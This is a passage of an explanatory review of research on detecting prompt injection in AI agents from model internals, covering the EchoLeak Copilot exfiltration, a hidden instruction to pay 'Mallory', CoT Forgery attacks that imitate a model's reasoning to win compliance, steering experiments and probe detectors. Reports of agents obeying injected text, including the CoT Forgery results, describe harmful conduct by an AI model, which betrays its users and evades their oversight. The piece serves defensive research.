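# Detecting from a Model's Internals Whether Untrusted Content Drives an Agent's Actions

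## What does it mean for untrusted content to drive an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it do things like search the web, read email, edit files and make payments. Much of the text it reads comes from people its user has never met. Any of them can put a command in a web page or an email, and the agent may carry it out as if its user had given it. Most defenses check the text that goes into the model or the actions that come out. Newer research examines the numbers the model computes in between, to try to tell whether a given action came from the user's request or from a stranger's text. How well that works depends on what "came from" means, and researchers have used it to mean several quite different things.

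### The agent loop

An agent works in steps. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give a formal picture of them. At step t the model receives a context Hₜ, which holds the user's task T, every action A the agent has taken so far and every observation O that came back:

Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

The model produces its next action from this context. The action may contain ordinary text, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, with a name such as "send money" and arguments such as a recipient and an amount. Software around the model runs the function and appends the result to the context, and the next step begins. When the model produces no tool call, the loop ends and its text becomes the answer.

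The agent should take instructions only from its principal, meaning the user and the operator who deploys it. Everything that someone else may have written is untrusted content, even if it is honest. But, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) explains, the software joins text from every source into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same layers of the model process the whole sequence. Tags mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, but the model heeds them only because of its training, and does so imperfectly. Free-form language also can't be checked against a fixed format, as the values in a database query can.

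### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (*Not what you've signed up for*, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack that places instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. They pointed out that an application that fetches text can take in text from people who have no access to the application, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They compared processing such text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat feature, where instructions on a web page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them.

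The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an email worded like a normal business request to a human, which gets it past Microsoft's injection filter. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions, and adds an image link to its answer with confidential data in the link's address. The chat window loads images automatically, so the data leaves without a click. Two other safeguards also failed. Copilot removed ordinary external links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser blocked unknown domains,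 but the attacker routed the link through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser allowed.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack works on a real product, but it is little evidence of how often anyone uses it. There are signs of use elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

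### The payment to Alice

A payment example, adapted from *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), makes the terms easier to distinguish. A user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, which is in a file, so the agent opens the file. The file contains the number and a hidden request that someone else wrote to send the money to Mallory. Six facts about this situation can vary more or less independently.

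| Term | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Injection presence | The model's input contains the line about Mallory, wherever it sits and whatever the model does with it. |
| Exposure | The latest tool result contains the line, because the agent has just opened the file. |
| Recognition | The model's written reasoning, or some readable internal state, identifies the line as an attack. |
| Influence | Changing or removing the line would change the agent's action, or the probability of that action. |
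| Compromise | The agent carries out the injected instruction and pays Mallory. |
| Authorization | The user has permitted the payment that the agent makes. |

Presence and exposure differ in timing. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure by labeling each of the agent's turns according to whether the most recent tool result contains an attack. Suppose the agent opens the file and then checks the account balance. The line about Mallory is still in the context and can still do harm, but the label returns to negative because the latest tool result is clean.

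Exposure without compromise is common. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a real-world case from December 2026, in which a developer's routine cloud queries, made through an AI agent, returned 7,153 bytes of text addressed to the agent, including a request for the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its own service had sent the text, called it a measure against automated abuse, and promised to stop. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no public evidence that anyone else's agent did. An injection detector that raised an alarm here would have been right that an injection was present and that the agent was exposed to it, but as far as anyone knows, no agent was compromised.

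A model can also recognize the risk from an injection and still not defend against it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had just received an injection and their detector had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, according to Gupta and Tembey's summary, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took an action that did nothing to defend against it. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. In another 30.9%, the model's reasoning did not explicitly discuss the risk. These figures come from one small model and only from turns the detector had flagged, so they are poor evidence of how often stronger agents behave this way.

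Untrusted content can also influence an agent without compromising it. The hidden line might lead the agent to pause and ask the user for confirmation, which is a changed action but a good outcome. Most benchmarks are badly suited to studying such cases. *AgentDrift* (2026) compares existing benchmarks of attack success and finds that none has a separate label for attacks that reached the agent but failed.

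Unlike the other five facts, authorization depends on what the user asked for, so information about the model can't settle it. The user chose Alice, and the file only supplied a number the agent needed to carry out the request. Users can also give content more influence than that. He and colleagues give the example of a request to email one person if a web page is in English and a different person if it is not. The user has authorized the page's language to determine which of the two gets the email, but has not authorized the page to add a third recipient. At the extreme, a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file lets the file determine nearly everything the agent does, and He and colleagues exclude such cases from the scope of their defense.

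### What "drives" means

Untrusted content drives an action if removing or changing the content, while holding everything else fixed, would change the action or make it less likely. The definition includes probability because a model usually samples its output and can act differently on two runs with identical input.

He and colleagues turn this into a quantity for each tool call c, which they call the control effect:

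control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call in the real context, and p₀(c) is its probability in an imagined context where tool results still supply facts but cannot otherwise influence the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent pays Mallory with probability 0.60 when the hidden line is present and 0.001 when it is neutralized. The control effect is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.001, or about 6.4. If the corresponding probabilities for paying Alice are 0.39 and 0.98, the control effect is about −0.9, which is negative because the line made that payment less likely.

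Whether untrusted content counts as driving an action depends almost entirely on what the test deletes for comparison. If it deletes only the hidden line, the agent still pays Alice. Deleting the whole file stops that payment too, because the agent no longer has an account number. By the second test, the honest payment depends on untrusted content just as much as the theft does. He and colleagues note that it would be circular to avoid this by deleting exactly the text that made a particular call likely, since finding that text is the original problem. Their imagined context is therefore an ideal that real tests can only approximate.

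It also helps to specify the kind of cause. A cause is necessary if the action would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it brings about the action whatever else is in the context. Alice's account number is necessary for the payment to Alice but not sufficient, because an agent that opened the file for another purpose would have no reason to pay anyone. The hidden line would be sufficient if the agent paid Mallory even when the user had asked only for a summary of the file. Often the line will work only because the user has already asked for a payment, in which case the request and the line are both necessary and neither is sufficient alone. A cause can also contribute without being necessary or sufficient. For example, an email describing Mallory as Alice's accountant might raise the chance of the wrong payment from 20% to 30%.

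Testing dependence by deleting one passage at a time can miss an attack that caused the agent's action. Suppose the attacker has put the same line in two files, and the agent has read both. The agent still pays Mallory when only one copy is deleted, so the test wrongly finds that neither copy had an effect. The test has to delete both copies together to show that the attack caused the payment.

Content can also cause an action without giving a good reason for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, separates the evidence that supports a decision from the events that influenced it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence that supports it.

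### Extra tools and altered arguments

Injections differ in how much of the agent's plan they need to change. Work by He and colleagues distinguishes attacks on control flow, which need a tool that the user's task does not, from attacks on data flow, which use the expected tools and change only their inputs. If the hidden line asked the agent to email the user's bank statement to Mallory, it would be attacking control flow, because making a payment doesn't require an email tool. Sending the payment to Mallory is an attack on data flow, because the agent calls the same function it would have called anyway, with a different recipient.

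A list of permitted tools stops the email but not the change of recipient. The difference also matters for research on a model's internals. When an attack changes only an argument, the decision to make a payment still came from the user, and the attacker supplied one field of the call. Different parts of the call then have different causes, and a method that gives the whole call one score can miss the field the attacker supplied.

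Some evidence suggests that small changes are also harder for models to resist. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *On Task, Off Track*, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one of their banking tasks, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 starting on 1 April. An unrelated attack asks the agent to change the user's password. The closely related attacks ask it to schedule the same payment for 2 April, or to make the amount 51.0. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, the unrelated attacks succeeded in 0% to 2.2% of single attempts, depending on the model. Attacks that made the expected step harmful, like the larger amount, succeeded in 1.4% to 5.7%, and attacks that made it incorrect, like the change of date, succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4%. The order was the same on a second agent benchmark, AgentDyn,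 where the highest rates were 4.2% for unrelated attacks, 12.6% for harmful changes and 17.0% for incorrect ones.

Gong and colleagues use a simple counterfactual test, counting a deviation only if the same agent does not produce it in a run without the injection. Some of the gap between attack types could come from the measurement, because for closely related attacks they mostly checked whether the agent issued the specified call, while for unrelated attacks they checked the final state of the simulated accounts. I expect the direction of the gap to hold up, though its size might not.

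### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Dong and colleagues studied models including one with 32 layers and one with 78. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running total for a token is its residual stream. The value of this total at a given layer is called the token's hidden state or activation.

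Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens that came before and mixes in information from them in proportion. In a standard transformer, the line about Mallory can affect the position where the agent starts to write a recipient only through attention. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A tool call is a series of tokens produced this way. The model must process its whole input before it produces the first of them, so a detector can run on the hidden states before the action exists.

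Researchers use four main kinds of tool on these internals:

- A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a hidden state. A linear probe computes z = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and training on labeled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. A high z means "injection", or whatever else the labels marked.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states, or subtracts it, and observes how the output changes.
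- Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another, for instance from a run where the file had no hidden line, to see whether the payment goes back to Alice.
- Attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for an output, using attention weights, gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) or deletion.

A probe reads the model's hidden state without changing it, so a successful probe shows that the state carries information about the injection but doesn't show whether the model uses that information to choose its action. Patching and steering change the computation, so they can support causal claims, provided that the edit changes what the experimenter thinks it changes. Some attribution methods also intervene, for example by deleting part of the input, while others, such as inspecting attention weights,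 only observe the model.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing agents under attack. It simulates a bank, an office workspace, a Slack messaging account and a travel agency. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

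After each attack, fixed code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to determine whether it succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no malicious side effects. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

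An ASR depends on both the model and the attacks used. The company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate means about one success in 200 attempts, which offers little protection against an attacker who can try many times for free.

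Detectors need a different measure because they usually output a score, and whoever deploys them chooses the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three files with injections the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean files the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of an injected file and a clean one, the injected file scores higher in ten, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this detector would catch two of the three injections and raise one false alarm on the four clean files.

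The AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. Suppose the agent obeyed only the injection that scored 0.4, and someone uses the same scores to detect compromise. The one positive case outscores three of the six negative ones, so the AUROC for compromise is 0.5.

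## Why does a model treat text in a web page as an instruction?

Role tags mark the source of each passage, and the line about Mallory arrives in a passage tagged as a tool result. A model that relied on the tag would never follow that line as an instruction. Models sometimes follow such lines anyway, and the most developed explanation is that they infer who is speaking mainly from the wording, which an attacker controls, and only weakly from the tag. There is good evidence that wording outweighs tags inside the models researchers have probed, but it is still disputed whether this is what makes a model obey.

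### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

The system role holds standing rules from the company that provides or deploys the model, the user role holds the user's requests, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The tool role holds whatever tool calls return, including web pages, emails and files. Some models also have a role for their chain of thought (CoT), the working notes they write before they answer.

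The roles are supposed to differ in authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed a ranking in which system messages outrank user messages and tool results come last. When a low-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the low-ranked instruction. For web pages and other tool results, they trained it to ignore every instruction.

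OpenAI has since added a developer role, between the system and user roles, for companies that build products on its models. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a math tutor, where the developer's instruction not to give away answers takes priority over a student's request for one.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go through the roles from highest to lowest. The instructions in role i allow a set of responses Cᵢ, and the set of acceptable responses becomes:

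Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

An instruction from a lower-ranked role can narrow the model's choice of responses but can't override an instruction from a higher-ranked one. If the user asks for a payment to Alice and an instruction in the file is to send that payment to Mallory instead, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the file's instruction. But if the file's instruction is to make a second payment, to Mallory, the model can satisfy both by making both payments. The rule as written would then have the model follow the file's instruction, unless the user's request counts as forbidding payments it doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, avoids this problem by giving tool results no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them.

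Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the hierarchy more reliably, using conflicts between instructions that an attacking model kept making harder. The share of conflicts it resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human attackers, so about one human attack in eight still worked.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) points out that an ordinary model has only one starting vector, or embedding, for each token. This is partly why a model can mistake text in a web page for an instruction. The word "send" enters the first layer as the same vector whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's file, so the model has to work out from the surrounding text, over several layers, whether the word is part of an instruction to follow or just text to process.

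### How role probes work

When an agent obeys an instruction in a web page, the model may have represented the text as coming from the user, or it may have represented the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. The agent's behavior alone doesn't show which happened. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to distinguish the two.

A probe trained on real conversations could learn to detect either user tags or the way users write, because user text in those conversations has user tags and also sounds like a user, with questions and requests. Zverev and colleagues had a similar problem with a classifier they trained to distinguish the instructions in a dataset from the material the instructions were about. In an ordinary model, it fired on 39% of the tokens in injected instructions, compared with 12% of data tokens overall. The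 model may have been confusing data with instructions, or the classifier may have learned to recognize imperative sentences.

To remove differences in wording, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each passage, one each in system, user, chain-of-thought, assistant and tool tags. In many models the assistant's reply comes after a block of reasoning, which would push the assistant copy further along the sequence and let a probe learn position instead of the tag. The researchers therefore put random filler into that block and added matching filler before the other copies, so that only the tag could explain a difference between the copies' hidden states.

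They then trained a probe at each layer on the hidden states of the passage's own tokens, leaving out the tags. For a hidden state h, the probe computes one score for each role r and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. Userness is the probability that this formula gives to the user role at a token, and CoTness is the probability it gives to the chain of thought. If the user role scored 2 and the other four roles scored 0, for example, userness would be e²/(e² + 4), or about 65%.

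Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it worked on both held-out web text and real conversations. The second check shows that the probe carries over to dialogue. It can't show whether the probe responds to the style or the tag, because the two agree in correctly tagged dialogue, and separating them requires text in which they disagree.

### When wording and tags disagree

The first such test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. When Ye and colleagues removed every tag, the reasoning text still averaged 83%, although a probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have had nothing to detect. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same text averaged 85% CoTness and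 2% Userness.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. Each conversation appeared once with the user's messages in their proper tags and once wrapped entirely in tool tags, as if it had come from a web page.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
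| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wording of a text affects its Userness far more than the tag does. Changing the tag lowers Userness by 3 to 12 points, but the middle column still runs from 76% to 88%. It would be near zero if the tag alone determined Userness. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that the model internally represents text that imitates a role much as it represents text that really has that role.

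Position can produce the same effect. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% on the system role, while a real system message inserted 100 tokens in scored only about 5%.

A Userness of 88% means that the user role is the closest match among the roles the probe knows, because the probe has to divide 100% among them and has no "none of these" option. The hidden state could still contain a separate record of the true tag. Confusion is also weaker in realistic attacks than in these tests. When Ye and colleagues hid commands in 100 web pages that an agent read, the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The probing covers four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are smaller and older than the strongest agents in use now.

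### From role scores to successful attacks

If models trust text based on its style, attackers may gain the most by imitating the model's own reasoning, because a model normally acts on its own conclusions without rechecking them. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack called CoT Forgery, which adds a paragraph to a user message or web page that imitates the style of the target model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed.

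In one experiment, an agent was asked to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. The command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer closed models mostly resist this attack.

The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, forgeries that gave an absurd justification, such as the color of the user's shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite each forgery in plainer language while keeping its argument, a step they call destyling, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's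 reasoning lowered the rate from 61% to 42%.

They then checked whether the role scores predict which attacks work. For forged reasoning, they pooled 626 attempts, half in the original style and half destyled, and grouped them by the CoTness of the forged text. The attack success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

Users have no single style to imitate, so the researchers needed another way to vary Userness for ordinary injections into an agent's web pages. They kept one command fixed and changed only the text around it, using 212 framings. Some stated that the command came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the chat formatting of other models, and some gave no hint of a role. They measured Userness only on the command's tokens, which were identical every time. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate rose from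 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

An obvious worry is that framings which claim to come from the user are simply better attacks, and that Userness goes up alongside them. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of success from several factors at once:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the framing claims to be the user) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool)

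For attacks that claim to come from the user, the formula gives a success rate of about 33% when Userness is 0.1 and about 75% when it is 0.4, so Userness predicts success even among attacks that make the same claim. The scores are less effective for detecting attacks. Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probes into a detector in an exploratory test and got AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.82.

Ye and colleagues also go beyond their data when they argue that models resist injections by recognizing familiar attacks rather than by tracking roles correctly. The training by Guo and colleagues improved resistance to kinds of attack that were not in the training set, which is hard to explain as memory of particular attacks. But they measured only behavior, so the improvement could have come from better role tracking or from more general recognition of attacks.

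### Does role confusion cause the model to obey?

Two causal stories fit everything so far:

- Wording changes the model's internal representation of the role, and that representation makes the model comply.
- Wording changes the representation of the role and separately makes the model comply, so the role score rises with ASR but has no effect on it.

The destyling experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because rewriting the text would lower both CoTness and ASR under either one. Distinguishing between them requires changing the representation without changing the text.

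Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, tried this on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. He first repeated the main experiments and got results in the same direction, though the effect of style was weaker at the layer Ye and colleagues had used (about 67%) than at an earlier one (about 87%). He then took 16 harmful requests, each with a styled and a destyled forgery, and steered the hidden states along the probe's CoT direction. This changed the CoTness reading but not the model's behavior. With CoTness pushed to about 0.93 for both kinds of forgery, the destyled ones still succeeded 25% of the time and the styled ones 75%.

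After another check, Mogford withdrew his conclusion that this result supports the second story. He built a direction from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused. Steering along it should change compliance if steering along any direction does. Steering destyled forgeries toward compliance lowered ASR from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it. Steering styled forgeries toward refusal lowered ASR from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests, that is a difference of one request in the first case and two in the second. Since his steering couldn't change behavior even along a direction built to change it, its failure along the CoT direction is not evidence about CoTness either way.

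Mogford used activation patching to copy the hidden states of the destyled forgery into the run with the styled one. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. He also swapped only the part of the state that the role probe reads, amplified until it was large enough to affect behavior. He could not distinguish the result from that of an equally large change in a random set of directions, so the experiment doesn't show that the role component caused the effect.

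The test can't show that the two effects are equal, because a sample of 16 is too small. It also only measured whether a change could stop a working attack, which almost any disturbance might do. Testing whether the change can make a failing attack succeed is more demanding, because random damage is unlikely to produce a coherent harmful action.

Mogford gives a further reason to think the role score doesn't drive compliance, which is that about 95% of the difference between the hidden states of styled and destyled text lies outside the directions the role probe reads. I think this is weak evidence, because rewriting a paragraph changes many things that are mostly irrelevant to whether the model complies, and a small component of the difference can still have a large effect. For example, in *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could read whether text was an instruction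 or data (a different sense of "role" from the tag) with an AUROC of 0.924 when they controlled for format, and they reproduced most of a change in tool choice by patching one such direction.

The stronger clue is that CoTness stopped predicting which forgeries worked when they all had the same style. The rise from 9% to 90% would then mostly reflect the difference between styled and destyled text and add little to the destyling result.

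### The authors' reply

Charles Ye agreed in the comments on Mogford's post that the probe's direction measures the model's role feature but is not itself the causal feature. He also said that the team's early steering results were not robust. He claims that role confusion causes compliance, regardless of which direction represents it. He supports this claim with an argument modeled on instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't manipulate a suspected cause directly.

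An instrument is something that shifts the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Here the instrument Z is the framing around the command, the suspected cause X is role confusion, with Userness as its measure, and the outcome Y is whether the attack succeeds. For an instrument with two settings, the standard estimate of the effect is:

effect of X on Y = (change in Y between the settings) / (change in X between the settings)

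Suppose, with invented numbers, that claiming to be the user raises Userness from 0.2 to 0.6 and the attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to 40%. The estimated effect of Userness is 0.30/0.40, or 7.5 percentage points of ASR for each 0.1 of Userness. If half of the rise in ASR had a cause other than Userness, the data would look the same, but the true effect would be half as large.

Ye argues by elimination that there is no other explanation for the link between the Userness score and the attack's success. The attack's success can't cause the score, because the model computes its hidden states for the command before it acts. The remaining alternative is a hidden third factor that causes both. This factor would have to change with the real tags when the words stay the same, since that is how the probe learned Userness. It would also have to respond to false claims about the role and affect compliance.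 Ye concludes that anything with all three properties is either the role itself or a component of it.

The first step holds, but the second wrongly assumes that one factor must have all three properties. The framing itself can be the common cause. It could raise Userness and also make the command stand out from the surrounding page, or suggest that the page has ended and a new message has begun. Neither of those last two effects has to change with the real tags. The regression partly addresses this by comparing framings that claim the same role, but those framings still differ in formatting, which could also act both through Userness and in another way. Ye concedes that the cause is harder to isolate in the forged-reasoning case, because destyling changes many things at once. He thinks CoTness fails to predict success within a style because it varies too little there, which is possible but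 doesn't supply the missing evidence.

### Steering from tool to user

A later experiment on gpt-oss-20b intervened directly and got a much larger effect. The experimenters hid the same command in a web page in two versions, one claiming to come from the user and one claiming to come from a tool. They recorded the hidden states of the command's tokens at layer 11 and subtracted the average for the tool version from the average for the user version, which gives a direction v. They then steered the command's hidden states in the tool version:

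h′ = h + α (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here α is the strength of the added direction, as a fraction of the hidden state's length. As α rose, the layer-14 role probe's score for how user-like the command was also rose, reaching nearly 100% before α reached one half. ASR rose too, from almost 0 to nearly 80%, with 50 attempts at each strength. Subtracting the direction from the version that claimed to be the user reduced ASR to nearly 0. Random directions, with 20 attempts at each strength, did not produce the same increase.

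This steering passes the test that Mogford's failed, and it makes a failing attack succeed, which random damage rarely does. It also answers part of the objection to Ye's argument. The steered version was still presented as tool output, so the visible framing can't explain the rise in attack success. Something in the command's hidden states is enough to make the agent obey.

It is less certain what the direction represents. It contains everything that differs between the two versions, which could include a general signal to carry out the text as well as a signal that the user wrote it. Steering along either might raise both Userness and ASR. One way to separate them would be to have the user send a letter to translate, which the agent should treat as data, and test whether steering along the direction makes the agent obey instructions in the letter. The experiment also covered only one model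 and one kind of attack. It did not steer CoTness, so the causal question about forged reasoning is unchanged since Mogford's work.

### A model with a built-in role marker

Zverev and colleagues built the role signal themselves, so it is clear what their intervention changes. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees before the first layer. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x). The word "send" therefore has a different vector in a file than in an instruction. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, the average attack success rate across six models was 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection, compared with 14.7% for models that used tags and a written explanation of them. On a harder benchmark, the rates were 36% and 45%.

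To test for a causal effect, Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data and removed the rotation from that instruction alone. The model carried out the hidden instruction almost twice as often, although the words and their positions stayed the same. In this model, the internal marking of a passage as instruction or data therefore affects whether the model obeys it. The result applies to ordinary models only by analogy. Because they have no such rotation, an experimenter has to estimate a role direction from examples, and the estimate also includes any other differences between those examples.

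## Can a probe tell that the agent has just read an injection?

A monitor can detect that an agent has just read an injection without explaining why the model obeys it, and linear probes score well on benchmarks for this task. Across eight models, they distinguish turns where the agent has just read an injection from other turns with an AUROC of at least 0.93. But a classifier that sees only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the model, scores nearly as high on the same kind of test. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections, and high-scoring probes can still raise false alarms on most of the harmless conversations that resemble an attack.

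### Comparing the model before and after it reads

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built an early detector of this kind, TaskTracker, at Microsoft and described it in *Get my drift?*. They thought that defining what counts as an instruction, or as a malicious one, would be too error-prone, so they looked for a trace of how the model reacts to the text it reads.

TaskTracker runs the model twice, once on the user's request alone and once on the request together with the outside text. Both times it wraps the input in a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and it records the hidden state h of the last token before the model writes anything. The difference between the two states is the activation delta:

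Δ = h(request + outside text) − h(request)

In the payment example, both runs contain the request to pay Alice, so the subtraction removes much of what that request contributes. The difference, Δ, should reflect some new facts if the file holds only an account number, and a second request as well if the file also holds the line about Mallory. A logistic regression then classifies Δ as clean or poisoned. Because each request serves as its own baseline, the detector doesn't need a list of possible user requests.

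Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes on encyclopedia paragraphs, with and without an inserted task such as a trivia question. Jailbreaks and malicious instructions appeared only in the test data. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer still reached an AUROC above 0.99. The distance between the two states was about the same whether or not the model went on to carry out the injected task.

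A detector could get such a score by reacting to any question in the text. To check this, the researchers compared paragraphs that put a question to the model with paragraphs that worked the same question into the prose and answered it. On the smallest model, AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7, close to chance, and 0.99 at layer 15. The middle and late layers therefore contain information more specific than whether the text includes a question.

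AUROC dropped to 0.934 on a private set of about 13,000 harder, less familiar examples, including very long documents and synthetic emails, and returned to 0.989 only after retraining on similar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) criticizes TaskTracker for training and testing within the same source datasets. The criticism is only partly fair, since the test data included a second question-answering dataset and new sources of injected text, but tests on held-out datasets support the general concern. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained detectors of malicious prompts on all datasets but one and tested them on the one left out, and probes on raw activations reached 0.912. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same test to 29 datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.918. In the training data, malicious intent was correlated with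 surface features of particular datasets, and the probes had learned to detect a combination of the two.

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later detector, uses a single run instead of comparing two. It gives the model only the outside text and reads the residual stream at the last token. Zou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and chose the layer that did best on held-out training data. On average, the detector flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. They also ran TaskTracker on the same clean texts, and it flagged 86% and 71% of those in two datasets of long documents. This comparison deserves some caution because they were testing a rival to their own detector.

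PIShield relies on injections being instructions, which ordinary data usually is not. This is also its likely weak point, because work email is full of instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting. A detector of instructions in general cannot distinguish them from injections.

### The exposure probe, step by step

Both detectors classify a single block of outside text, but an agent may read a dozen tool results in one run, with an injection in only one of them. Dong and colleagues adapt the method to this case, using the exposure label from the first section, which depends only on the latest tool result.

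They read the hidden state at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, before the model has written anything. On the two models where they compared positions, the signal was strongest around this marker. It could persist through the model's written reasoning, but it weakened once the model had made a tool call.

Every layer gets a separate probe. After rescaling each number in the hidden state h by its mean and spread in the training data, the probe computes the usual linear score z and turns it into a probability of exposure:

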